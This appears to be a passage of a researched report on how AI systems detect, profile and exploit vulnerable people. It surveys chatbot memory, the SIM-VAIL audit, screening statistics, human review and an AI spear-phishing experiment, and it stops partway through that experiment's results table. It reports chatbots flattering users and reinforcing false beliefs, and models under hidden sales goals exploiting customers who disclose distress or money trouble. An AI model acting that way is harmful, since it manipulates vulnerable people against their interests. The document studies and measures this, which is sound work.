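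The researchers conclude that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure measures how many of an entry's words also appear somewhere in the user's history, so even a false statement could score well. In a more useful check, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversations. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of the last group may have come from uploaded files it couldn't access. Even an entry faithful to the conversations can be wrong about the person. If Marta asks, on her sister's behalf, how to cope with panic attacks, ChatGPT might record that Marta has them.

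Zaman and Hoque found that the memory system also tended to summarize temporary symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits, so two bad weeks in March could still affect ChatGPT's replies to Marta in September.

Neither study tested whether ChatGPT used its memories to influence anyone. Both examined separate entries that ChatGPT saved during conversations, but in 2026 OpenAI introduced a background process called "dreaming", which combines information from many conversations and keeps it up to date. The 96% and 52% figures therefore describe an older system, and researchers would need new data to learn what the current one keeps.

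### The SIM-VAIL audit

A chatbot can also harm vulnerable people without treating them differently. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes an audit called SIM-VAIL, which looked for conversations where ordinary supportive behaviour makes a psychological problem worse. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may ask whether a door handle is contaminated. Reassurance brings brief relief, which teaches the person to ask again. The researchers call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop.

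The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). Each user also had one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting approval for a risky action or relying on the chatbot for emotional support. Each of the 30 resulting kinds of user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

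Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 measures relevant to mental health, including overall concerning behaviour, flattery, reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence and responding badly to signs of self-harm. Concerning behaviour was highest with simulated psychosis and mania and lowest with OCD, and it usually built up over several exchanges. Scores varied widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, and GPT-5, the next best, averaged 3.02. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been tested with a copy of itself playing the user, but it still had the lowest score when GPT-5 played the user and did the scoring. All nine chatbots are now old, and newer versions were generally safer than their predecessors, except for Grok.

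The preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), relied on one psychiatrist from the research team to check the automated scores. During peer review, a reviewer objected that the study had too little human validation, and the editors asked for several experts, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The researchers then recruited 27 doctors, who rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written each reply or how the automated judge had scored it.

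The doctors' ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. The automated judge therefore agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, which is an easy standard to meet because 0.41 is low. Most of the doctors didn't disclose a specialty, and the article mentions no psychiatrists among those who did. They also saw only one message and one reply at a time, so they couldn't check the finding that harm builds up over a conversation. For whole conversations, the human check was still the psychiatrist on the team, who scored a third of them and agreed well with the judge (0.73).

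The doctors also rated the simulated users as realistic, with 80% of ratings at 4 or 5 out of 5. But these users may not be representative of real patients, because they were told to steer the chatbot towards a failure and the conversation ended once they judged that they had succeeded. The scores therefore show what can go wrong under pressure, but they don't measure how often real patients would encounter these failures.

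SIM-VAIL included psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, and the chatbots behaved significantly better with them. The two groups made different requests, so this doesn't establish that the chatbots treated vulnerable people worse. In the article's supplement, the instructions for a depressed user who wants reassurance involve skipping therapy, while those for a healthy user involve things like putting off a difficult email. A chatbot that told both users to take a break would get a worse score with the depressed one. The comparison shows that the same habits are riskier with some people, which is the researchers' main point, but it can't show that a chatbot has identified those people.

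### Varying only the signs of vulnerability

To test whether a chatbot singles out susceptible users, an evaluator has to keep the request the same and change only the signs of vulnerability. Suppose Marta asks whether to take a cash refund or a voucher for a cancelled flight. In one version of her message she says that money is very tight, and in the other she says that money is no problem. The messages are otherwise identical, so if the replies differ consistently over many repetitions, that sentence must be the cause.

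A difference isn't necessarily harmful. A good adviser might recommend the refund more firmly if Marta were short of cash. The chatbot would be exploiting her if it used her lack of money to argue for the worse offer. The evaluator therefore needs to know what the chatbot would recommend if it had nothing to gain, and how its reply uses what she disclosed.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 15 models, including recent ones. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each and asked every model up to 20 times which option it recommended. When a model consistently recommended one option, they added a goal of selling the other to the hidden instructions that a business gives its assistant, so that the goal conflicted with the model's own advice. The instructions did not tell the model to look for vulnerable customers, though one version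 did ask it to consider what the customer wanted and feared.

The researchers counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to choose what the assistant was trying to sell, to decide at once or to stop asking other people. Expressing sympathy or explaining the costs didn't count. They applied the same rule to financially comfortable customers, since an assistant can also tell them to buy the expensive option because they can afford it.

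They then calculated how much more the sales goal raised exploitation of vulnerable customers than of comfortable ones. For example, an assistant with no sales goal might exploit 4% of customers who are short of money and 2% of those who aren't, compared with 30% and 15% when it has one. The goal adds 26 percentage points for the first group and 13 for the second, so the targeting effect is the difference, 13 points. Without the second group, an evaluator would attribute all 26 points to targeting, although half of that increase comes from the assistant being pushier with everyone.

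When the sales goal was stated openly, 12 of the 15 models targeted customers who disclosed distress or money trouble. The effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble across the nine models with downloadable weights, and 19.4 and 21.6 in the newest Gemini model tested. But customers with nobody to talk to fared no worse than others, and those who admitted knowing little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who knew a lot.

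Two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-5.4-mini often pursued the sales goal but exploited customers with money trouble less than financially comfortable ones. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pursued the goal. More capable models therefore don't inevitably target susceptible users.

Judging exploitation is harder than spotting a sales pitch. Two people who labelled 300 replies agreed less about whether a reply was exploitative (0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than about whether it promoted the sales goal (0.90). When the two automated judges agreed on a label, it matched the human label 96% of the time, but that figure covers only the 252 replies on which the two people agreed. It leaves out the borderline cases, where mistakes are most likely.

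It may be impossible to tell from a reply alone whether it is exploitative. The researchers replaced the disclosed sentence in the customer's message with its opposite and left the reply unchanged. In 4,226 cases, the judges called the same reply exploitative with one message and acceptable with the other, so an evaluator who read only the reply would have to guess.

The same method could test the other systems in this section. For a chatbot trained on approval, an evaluator could send matched messages before and after training and see whether the gap between its replies to different users widens. For a chatbot with a memory, the evaluator could keep the conversation the same and change one stored entry. Neither test would catch the harm SIM-VAIL tested for, because a chatbot that gives everyone the same unhelpful reassurance shows no gap.

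The customers in Jiang and colleagues' test also stated their vulnerability outright, so the test shows how an assistant responds to a disclosed weakness, but not whether it can detect one that nobody mentioned. To test that, researchers could have volunteers fill in a questionnaire on loneliness, for example, and then write to a chatbot in their own words about an unrelated decision. If the chatbot replied differently to lonely volunteers than to others who asked the same thing, it would be responding to signs of loneliness in their writing, or to something associated with loneliness, such as age.

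Whether people act on the replies is a separate question. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which real people took advice from GPT-4o while it had a hidden goal. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and colleagues, which found that how often a model tried to manipulate people didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded. A model with a large targeting effect may therefore do less harm than one that rarely targets people but persuades them more often.

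## Calculating how many flagged people are really vulnerable

A hypothetical system flags people who are unusually easy to exploit. In validation, it flagged 80% of the people who had this vulnerability (its sensitivity) and did not flag 90% of those who didn't (its specificity). If it then flags a woman named Marta, the probability that she is vulnerable may be as low as 14%, rather than 80% or 90%.

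### The effect of the base rate

The calculation also needs the base rate, the share of the population that has the vulnerability. If it is 2%, then 200 people in a population of 10,000 are vulnerable and 9,800 are not. The system flags 160 of the 200 vulnerable people and 10% of the other 9,800, which is 980 people, for a total of 1,140. The share of flagged people who are vulnerable, called the positive predictive value, is therefore 160 out of 1,140, or 14%.

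The flag is useful because it raises Marta's chance of being vulnerable from 2% to 14%, but the odds are still about six to one that she isn't vulnerable. The system's overall accuracy of about 90% doesn't show how often its flags are wrong. A system that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate, because only 2% of people are vulnerable.

The same system does much better where the vulnerability is common. The table gives the results for 10,000 people at three base rates.

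| Base rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 40 | 14% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| 53% | 4,240 | 470 | 1,060 | 90% |

The general formula, an application of Bayes' rule, is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

For the first row, this is (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98), or 0.016 / 0.114, which is 0.14.

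A quicker method uses the positive likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the share of non-vulnerable people whom the system flags, here 80% / 10% = 8. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. At a base rate of 2%, the odds that a person is vulnerable are 1 to 49 before the flag and 8 to 49 after it, which is a probability of 8/57, or 14%.

The third row uses the FCA's figure for British adults. It shows that a developer can get a high positive predictive value just by defining vulnerability broadly.

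When a vulnerability is rare, improving the sensitivity hardly raises the positive predictive value. If the system in the first row caught all 200 vulnerable people, its positive predictive value would rise only to 17%, because the 980 false alarms would remain. For half of its flags to be right, its specificity would have to rise from 90% to 98.4%.

The 2% base rate may be too low for Marta, who is divorced and in debt. Perhaps 20% of people in her position are vulnerable. But a calculation that starts from 20% also needs the system's sensitivity and specificity measured on people like her, or it could count the divorce and the debt twice. If the system flagged her because of them, it probably flags most divorced people with debts, which would put its specificity among those people well below 90%.

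### What a correlation means for one person

Many systems produce a score rather than a yes or no, and researchers report how well it correlates with a questionnaire. Peters and Matz found an average correlation of 0.31 for GPT-4 on Facebook posts. If the correlation were slightly higher, at 0.35, and both sets of scores followed a bell curve, about 24% of the people flagged for being in the top tenth of predicted scores would also be in the top tenth on the questionnaire, compared with 10% of people picked at random.

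A short simulation can confirm this. It gives each of a million imaginary people a random true score, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person's predicted score is their true score multiplied by 0.35, plus random noise multiplied by 0.937 (the square root of 1 − 0.35²), which produces a correlation of 0.35 between the two scores. The simulation then sorts the people by predicted score and counts how many of the top tenth also have a true score in the top tenth.

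Among 10,000 people, the system would flag 1,000, of whom about 240 would really belong in the top tenth. It would miss the other 760 people who belong there. About 26% of the flagged people would have true scores below the population average. So if an agent put Marta in the top tenth for neuroticism, her true score would be slightly more likely to be below average than in the top tenth.

The table applies the same calculation to some of the correlations found for trait inference.

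| Correlation | Example | Share of the predicted top tenth really in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random guessing | 10% |
| 0.13 | Neuroticism from Italian Facebook posts | 14% |
| 0.35 | The example above | 24% |
| 0.72 | Neuroticism from life stories | 49% |

Even the model with the best result, which was trained for the purpose and used long interviews, would be wrong about half of the people it placed in the top tenth. More extreme cases are even harder to identify. At a correlation of 0.35, only about 10% of the people predicted to be in the top 2% are really there.

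The flagged tenth would still average about 0.6 standard deviations above the population average on the true trait, which may be enough for an advertiser.

### Predicting suicide from health records

These examples use invented base rates and idealised bell curves. Real figures are available from protective screening, in which an organisation tries to find people who need help, and sometimes the records also show which predictions were correct. Suicide prediction is the best-documented case because hospitals and registries record the outcome regardless of what was predicted.

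In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), Spittal, Guo and colleagues combined the results of 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms mostly used hospital records, insurance claims and national registries, which are much richer and more reliable than public posts. In the studies that followed a whole group of patients over time, the algorithms predicted suicide with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide, which had a base rate of 0.7% a year, and 17% for self-harm treated in hospital, which had a base rate of 2.1%.

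The algorithms missed more than half of the people who died by suicide, and about 94 of every 100 people they flagged did not die that way. Spittal and colleagues conclude that hospitals using such flags to allocate intensive care would give it mostly to the wrong people. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm instead of trying to predict who will harm themselves again.

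These figures may overstate the algorithms' accuracy. When a study reported several algorithms, Spittal and colleagues used the one its authors thought fitted best. They also used the longest follow-up period, which gives the highest positive predictive value. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. However, some patients may have survived because somebody noticed the danger and treated them, and a correct warning about such a patient would count as a false alarm.

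The review also shows how an accurate statistic can make a prediction tool seem more useful than it is. In a study by Simon and colleagues of people with mental health visits, the top 5% by predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. But suicide in any 90-day period is so rare that the positive predictive value was about 0.3%, meaning that about three in every 1,000 warnings were correct.

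Some studies avoid the problem of rarity by recruiting roughly equal numbers of people with and without the outcome. Edgcomb and colleagues, for example, tested an algorithm on 600 children treated in emergency departments, 47% of whom had harmed themselves, and got a positive predictive value of 90%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 2%, the positive predictive value would be about 18%. This design can also inflate sensitivity. Pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in studies that used it and 46% in studies that followed a whole group.

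The length of time a prediction covers also changes the base rate. About 6.5% of people discharged from a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. For an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 20, which is better than the pooled results, the shorter period cuts the positive predictive value from 58% to 30%. The same applies to passing states such as loneliness, so a claim that Marta will be open to influence this week is more likely to be wrong than a claim that she will be at some point this year.

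### Detecting distress in chatbot conversations

Chatbot providers have an easier task, because they only have to notice what a person has written, not forecast what the person will do. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three readings found suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the model had flagged.

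The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six of the 600, a base rate of 1%. The model had flagged all six, along with five others, which gives a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%. That is far better than any of the pooled results for suicide prediction. But a flag counted as correct if the person mentioned suicide or self-harm, whether or not they later attempted it.

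The study also had only six cases. Its 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, and the true positive predictive value could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Human validation is expensive for rare vulnerabilities mainly because clinicians have to read so many conversations to find real cases. At a base rate of 1%, they would have to read about 10,000 random conversations to find 100. A trial with 200 volunteers can be useful for studying a common trait, but it would include only about four people with a vulnerability that affects 2% of the population.

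The Ash study also shows how false alarms add to clinicians' workload. In September 2025 the researchers sent clinicians every conversation that the model had flagged in at least one of its four readings, except those that a separate detector had already caught. The clinicians confirmed 45 of 276, or 16%. This was more reading than they could keep up with, so in December the researchers required the model to flag a conversation in three of the four readings. The clinicians then confirmed 35 of 68, or 51%. Raising a threshold usually means missing more real cases, but none of the September conversations flagged only once or twice turned out to be one in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources.

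A filter with high specificity on its developers' test data may have lower specificity on messages from elsewhere. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter developed by their employer, the health technology company Verily. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about a crisis, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. On 794 messages from an outside dataset, the sensitivity was almost the same, but the specificity fell to 85.9%. The researchers calculated that if 2% of messages concerned a crisis, the positive predictive value would be 72% based on the results from their own messages and 12% based on those from the outside dataset.

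The simulated crisis and non-crisis messages were probably too easy to tell apart. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, while the non-crisis messages covered topics such as appointments, insurance and laboratory results. A fairer test would include messages from people who are sad, joking or worried about a friend.

A high positive predictive value isn't enough either, as the same study's comparison with OpenAI's general moderation tool shows. On the simulated messages, OpenAI's tool would have had a positive predictive value of 90% at the same base rate, higher than Verily's filter, but only because it flagged so few messages that it missed 58% of the crisis ones.

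Crises are much rarer among all users of a general chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a base rate of 0.15%, a detector as sensitive and specific as the one in the Ash study would be right about only 15% of the people it flagged. The base rates are also uncertain, because OpenAI has to detect these conversations to count them. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users could produce the estimate for psychosis or mania even if no users had either.

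A positive predictive value can be high because the base rate was unusually high, which the published figure does not show. According to epocrates, a medical information service, a classifier for mental health content had 87% sensitivity, 95% specificity and a positive predictive value of 67% on 370 conversations between people and chatbots. These figures imply that about 10% of the conversations contained such content. If only 1% had, the positive predictive value would have been 15%.

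Missed cases have attracted more public attention than false alarms. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a test by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that assesses technology for families. Its testers posed as teenagers and wrote about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT alerted the parents only twice. OpenAI disputes the findings, partly because newly linked accounts can take several hours to activate. Common Sense Media replies that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

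Dividing the two alerts by the 251 prompts gives under 1%, but that isn't the sensitivity, because one alert can cover a whole conversation and not every message that warrants a helpline number warrants telling a parent. In separate tests, more than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts during conversations lasting up to an hour. If the accounts were active, that result is harder to explain in these ways.

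### Markers of gambling harm and banks' search for scam victims

Gambling companies hold detailed records of their customers' behaviour, but there is less evidence on how accurately these records can identify problem gamblers. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* describes a study in which Auer and Griffiths used online casino records to predict which players would report gambling problems. Their two models had areas under the curve of 0.73 and 0.67. This is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen player who reported problems higher than a randomly chosen player who didn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

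An area under the curve of 0.73 doesn't directly measure what share of flags are correct. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a model with this area that leaves 90% of ordinary players unflagged will catch about 34% of problem gamblers. If 2% of players have a problem, about 6% or 7% of the model's flags would be correct, meaning that they match what players say about themselves. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review, notes that studies of gambling harm test their systems against proxies like this rather than clinical diagnoses.

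Another approach is to narrow the group before screening it, as Britain's Gambling Commission is doing. According to *Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026), the regulator will have gambling companies check the credit records of their highest-spending customers, fewer than 3% of accounts once the scheme is complete. These customers are two to five times as likely as the wider population to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. If 4% of the wider population had defaulted, the rate among these customers would be 20% at the top of that range. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 8 would then be right 67% of the time among these customers, compared with 25% in the wider population.

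The check looks for recorded defaults and arrears, so it is closer to confirming a fact than to inferring a state of mind. A customer may have defaulted for reasons that have nothing to do with gambling. Rhodes also says in *Financial risk assessments pilot* (2026) that customers with little borrowing history won't be identified as high risk, because they have no record of arrears. Someone who has lost all their savings without ever taking out a loan could therefore pass the check.

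Public data on bank scam victims measure the money lost and refunded. *UK fraud losses rise as AI scams drive new warnings* (Bacudo, 2026) cites UK Finance's figure of £576.4 million lost in 2025 to scams in which the victim authorises the payment. Losses and refunds can't be used to calculate how many of the customers a bank warned were really being deceived. A customer who heeds a warning may never learn whether the payment was a scam, so the bank may not find out either.

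### Weighing the cost of an error against the cost of checking

The expected harm from acting on an unchecked flag is the probability that the flag is wrong multiplied by the harm done if it is wrong. A check is worth making if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the resources it uses.

The table uses the flag from the main example, which is wrong 86% of the time. The amounts are invented, and the calculation unrealistically assumes that reviewers are always right.

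| Response to the flag | Cost if the flag is wrong | Expected cost per flag | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster sends a message | $0.05 | $0.04 | $10 | No |
| A bank makes a supportive phone call | $5 | $4.30 | $10 | No |
| A bank refuses a loan | $2,000 | $1,720 | $50 | Yes |
| An employer rejects an applicant | $20,000 | $17,200 | $200 | Yes |

The phone call can be worthwhile even if nearly every flag is wrong. If a call that reaches a vulnerable customer does $500 worth of good and a needless call costs $5, the bank breaks even when about 1% of flags are right.

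Organisations can also reduce the harm each mistake does instead of the number of mistakes. ChatGPT's *Trusted Contact* feature can notify a person the user has chosen in advance if the user seems to be at risk of self-harm. The message gives only the general reason and no part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) states that a notification may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing, and staff review each one before it is sent. Rhodes similarly warns gambling companies against demanding documents or closing a customer's account whenever a check reveals financial trouble, and suggests milder steps such as deposit limits or less marketing.

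The first row of the table includes only the fraudster's costs, and the flags still lead to the 160 vulnerable people. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't make vulnerable people safe from a system, even though it is a good reason to doubt the system's assessment of Marta.

False positives limit fraudsters to some extent. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley treats fraud as a screening problem in which every target who yields nothing is a false positive. As potential victims become rarer, the share of them that a fraudster can profitably attack drops sharply. If a successful fraud brings in $500 and each failure costs $20 of somebody's time, about one attempt in 26 must succeed for the fraudster to break even. If a failure costs five cents, one in 10,000 is enough. Language models can now carry on the long conversations that used to take up a fraudster's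 time, so false positives probably protect people less than they did when Herley was writing.

In the other rows, the person harmed by an error is often not the one who decides whether to check. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, with the victim's bank and the recipient's bank splitting the cost equally (PSR, *APP scams performance report*, 2026). The maximum claim is £85,000 (Which?, *One year of the bank transfer fraud scheme*), so one missed victim can cost a bank up to £42,500. Banks therefore have a strong reason to catch more victims, but much less reason to worry about delaying a customer's legitimate house deposit for three days.

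An employer has even less reason to check, because it would have to pay the $200, while rejected applicants bear almost all of the $17,200 in the table. It also can't find the problem in its own records, because it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

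## Deciding what people must check before a profile is used

Human review improves a profile only if the reviewer can tell which of its conclusions are right, and that depends on the kind of conclusion. Marta can immediately tell whether an agent has confused her with someone who shares her name, but a psychiatrist who sees only her posts may do little better than chance at judging how much danger she is in. The amount of checking needed therefore varies between claims in the same profile.

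### How a reviewer changes the error rate

At a base rate of 2%, the hypothetical system correctly flagged 160 people and wrongly flagged 980. Suppose a reviewer judges every flag and is as accurate as the system, approving 80% of the flagged people who are vulnerable and rejecting 90% of those who aren't. The reviewer keeps 128 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so the positive predictive value rises from 14% to 57% (128 out of 226). But the reviewer also dismisses 32 vulnerable people the system had found. The system had already missed 40, so 72 of the 200 vulnerable people now go unnoticed.

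A hurried reviewer catches far fewer wrong flags. If the reviewer approves a random 70% of the flags unread and judges the other 30% as carefully as before, about 150 correct flags and 715 wrong ones remain, a positive predictive value of only 17%.

Reviewers may also be less accurate than the system. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* reports how well clinicians predicted which patients would injure themselves after treatment. They correctly identified 74% of the patients who did and 52% of those who didn't. The outcome and group differ from those in the example, but a reviewer with the same accuracy would raise the example's positive predictive value to only 20%.

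The 57% also holds only if the reviewer and the system make independent mistakes. The posts of the 980 wrongly flagged people resemble those of vulnerable people, so a reviewer who reads the same posts will find these people harder to clear than typical members of the public. If the reviewer clears only half of them, the positive predictive value falls to 21%.

| Reviewer | Right flags kept | Wrong flags kept | Positive predictive value |
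|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Judges every flag independently | 128 | 98 | 57% |
| Approves 70% unread, judges the rest | 150 | 715 | 17% |
| As accurate as the clinicians in the self-injury trial | 118 | 470 | 20% |
| Reads the same posts and is half fooled by them | 128 | 490 | 21% |

A reviewer's mistakes will be independent of the system's only if the reviewer has evidence the system didn't have, such as a bank statement or a conversation with Marta. Having this evidence may matter more than the reviewer's qualifications. Different parts of a profile need different evidence and different people to judge it.

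| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right person? | The person profiled, or an analyst | Something besides the name that ties each account to the person |
| Are the facts true? | The person profiled, or an analyst if the facts are public | The original source, or a document for private facts |
| Is the psychological inference right? | The person profiled for feelings, a clinician for a disorder | A questionnaire or an interview |
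| Will the person respond as predicted? | Nobody, from reading alone | Results from a trial |
| Should anyone act on it? | Someone who can refuse and who answers for the result | All of the above, and the person's own account |

### Identity and facts

Reviewers should check identity first, since every later check depends on it. It can also be the quickest check. Arvan and colleagues point out that a reviewer can confirm a scholar's university homepage at a glance. Marta has no such page, so matching her accounts to her will take longer.

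*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how often an AI agent profiles the wrong person. The agent researched about 50 volunteers. It found accurate and sufficient information about 88% of them and too little about 8%. For the remaining 4%, or about two people, it described somebody else. The volunteers had supplied their university and field of work when they signed up, so mix-ups would probably be more common without that help. Where people corrected the agent's research, they took about a minute on average, which is little time to spend on catching a profile of the wrong person.

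Marta knows the facts of her own life best, but she has reason to deny a debt when she applies for a loan and to exaggerate it when she asks for help with her bills. A bank can settle the matter with a document. Asking Marta is the best check available, but covert users, such as fraudsters and intelligence services, usually can't do that without revealing that they have a profile.

An analyst can verify any finding that has a public source. This kind of check can remove many findings, as when the two university reviewers together rejected 93 of an agent's 507. There was no answer key, so nobody knows how many of the rejected findings were true or how many of the accepted ones were false.

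### Whether analysts catch an agent's mistakes

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in open-source intelligence, which uses public or commercially available information. It concludes that researchers have demonstrated these systems far more than they have evaluated them. Collecting information was a main subject of 14 studies, analysing it of 12, verification of six and human review of four. One would expect better evidence from intelligence work, where analysts have long checked one another's sources.

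More than 20 of the studies named hallucination as a concern, but only one, a bachelor's thesis, measured how often an open-source intelligence system hallucinated. It found a rate of 4% after testing a single system on a private collection of documents. Palmieri and colleagues call human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in the field. None of the papers on agents tested whether the people overseeing the agents caught any errors.

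The little evidence the review found on reviewers is discouraging. In an experiment by Ranade and colleagues, ten professional threat hunters read genuine and machine-generated reports about cyberattacks and were as likely to believe the fakes as the real ones. Ten people are too few to establish how often reviewers are fooled, and the fakes were written to deceive, whereas most errors in a profile are accidental. Still, the result suggests that expertise alone won't keep a reviewer from believing a well-written falsehood.

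Palmieri and colleagues recommend that language models collect and sort information while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decision support. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the literature and that nobody has tested the arrangement in operation. The review's total of 74 studies overstates its evidence, because only 37 form its core and 14 others concern unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery. One person did all the screening, and one of the four main case studies is the first author's own system.

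The review is therefore good evidence that researchers had hardly tested oversight by mid-2026, but weak evidence that oversight works. Its recommendation depends on analysts having an ability that the reviewed studies never measured.

### Psychological inferences

Marta can report her own feelings in a questionnaire, but a clinician must check any claim that she has a disorder or may harm herself. Clinicians disagree about such claims more than one might expect, especially when they have only text.

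In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, clinical raters judged the suicide risk in 125 invented journal entries and gave exactly the same rating 56% of the time. Their kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.54. It was 0.12 for the 42 entries where they felt least sure and 1 for the 21 where they felt most sure. A clinician's "I can't tell from this" is therefore worth recording, unlike the confidence scores that GPT-4o attached to its personality ratings, and a review form that offers only "approve" and "reject" would lose it.

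People can disagree about how serious a case is and still agree on what to do. In the same study, a combination of language models matched the clinicians' consensus on the exact level of risk 66% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. It matched their consensus on which intervention to choose 92% of the time. A bank that is only deciding whether to offer Marta a phone call may not need a precise judgement of her state of mind.

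Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), where three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists had practised using the same eight written criteria, but their agreement on these ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable. Agreement was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm.

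Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle, not because they were careless. One approach put safety first, another focused on keeping the person engaged, and a third focused on culture. Adding more raters and averaging their scores wouldn't resolve this disagreement, and the average might be a view that none of them holds. The psychiatrists might have agreed more if they had been assessing people, because rating a chatbot's replies involves opinions about good therapy. But even when clinicians diagnosed real patients in field trials cited by Jafari and colleagues, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder.

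Concrete questions seem to help raters agree. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently sorted the same 20 posts into four levels of suicide risk using written definitions. Each pair disagreed on two or three posts, never by more than one level. A single psychiatrist labelled the other 496 posts, so this check covered only a small part of the dataset. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used a scale that replaces one overall judgement with 16 specific items, such as a recent loss or a previous suicide attempt. When other researchers validated the German version of the scale, raters' total scores agreed at 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

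High agreement between raters doesn't mean that they can predict suicide. Two nurses can agree that Marta has had a recent loss and both be wrong about what she will do. Thomas and colleagues stress that the scale records risk factors and doesn't estimate one person's probability of suicide. *Suicide risk assessment* cites Franklin and colleagues' meta-analysis of 365 long-term studies, which found that prediction of suicide attempts had not improved in 50 years and that any single risk factor predicted them barely better than chance.

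Using a second language model as the reviewer is cheaper than using a person, but the result may depend on which model is used. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared 880 automated raters that judged the same interviews for signs of depression. Two raters picked at random disagreed about 44% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin flips. Half of the raters flagged one participant whose questionnaire score indicated only mild symptoms and was well below the usual threshold for depression.

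Among the 75 raters that met minimum standards on three measures of accuracy, disagreement fell to 12%. But the researchers could identify those 75 only because they had the participants' questionnaire scores. An operator without such scores cannot tell whether it has chosen an accurate checker, and it could keep trying models until one agreed with the profile.

Asking the same model several times is even less informative, because it can repeat the same mistake each time. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), models rated how chatbots handled conversations about suicide. Each model's ratings agreed across five runs at 0.92 to 0.98, and the ratings of four different models agreed at 0.78. Yet when one of these models disagreed with the clinicians, the most common pattern was that a clinician rated a response as best practice and the model rated it as potentially very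 harmful.

### Predicted responses and the Heiding experiment

Checking a predicted response requires a trial that includes a generic message for comparison; a reviewer can't do it by reading alone. People sometimes cite the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues as if it had been such a trial.

The researchers randomly divided 101 volunteers, mostly students and others connected to universities, into four groups. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know that the emails would imitate phishing. An email counted as successful if the volunteer clicked on a link.

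| Group | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam email | 12% |
| Email written by human experts | 54% |
| Email researched and written by AI | 54% |
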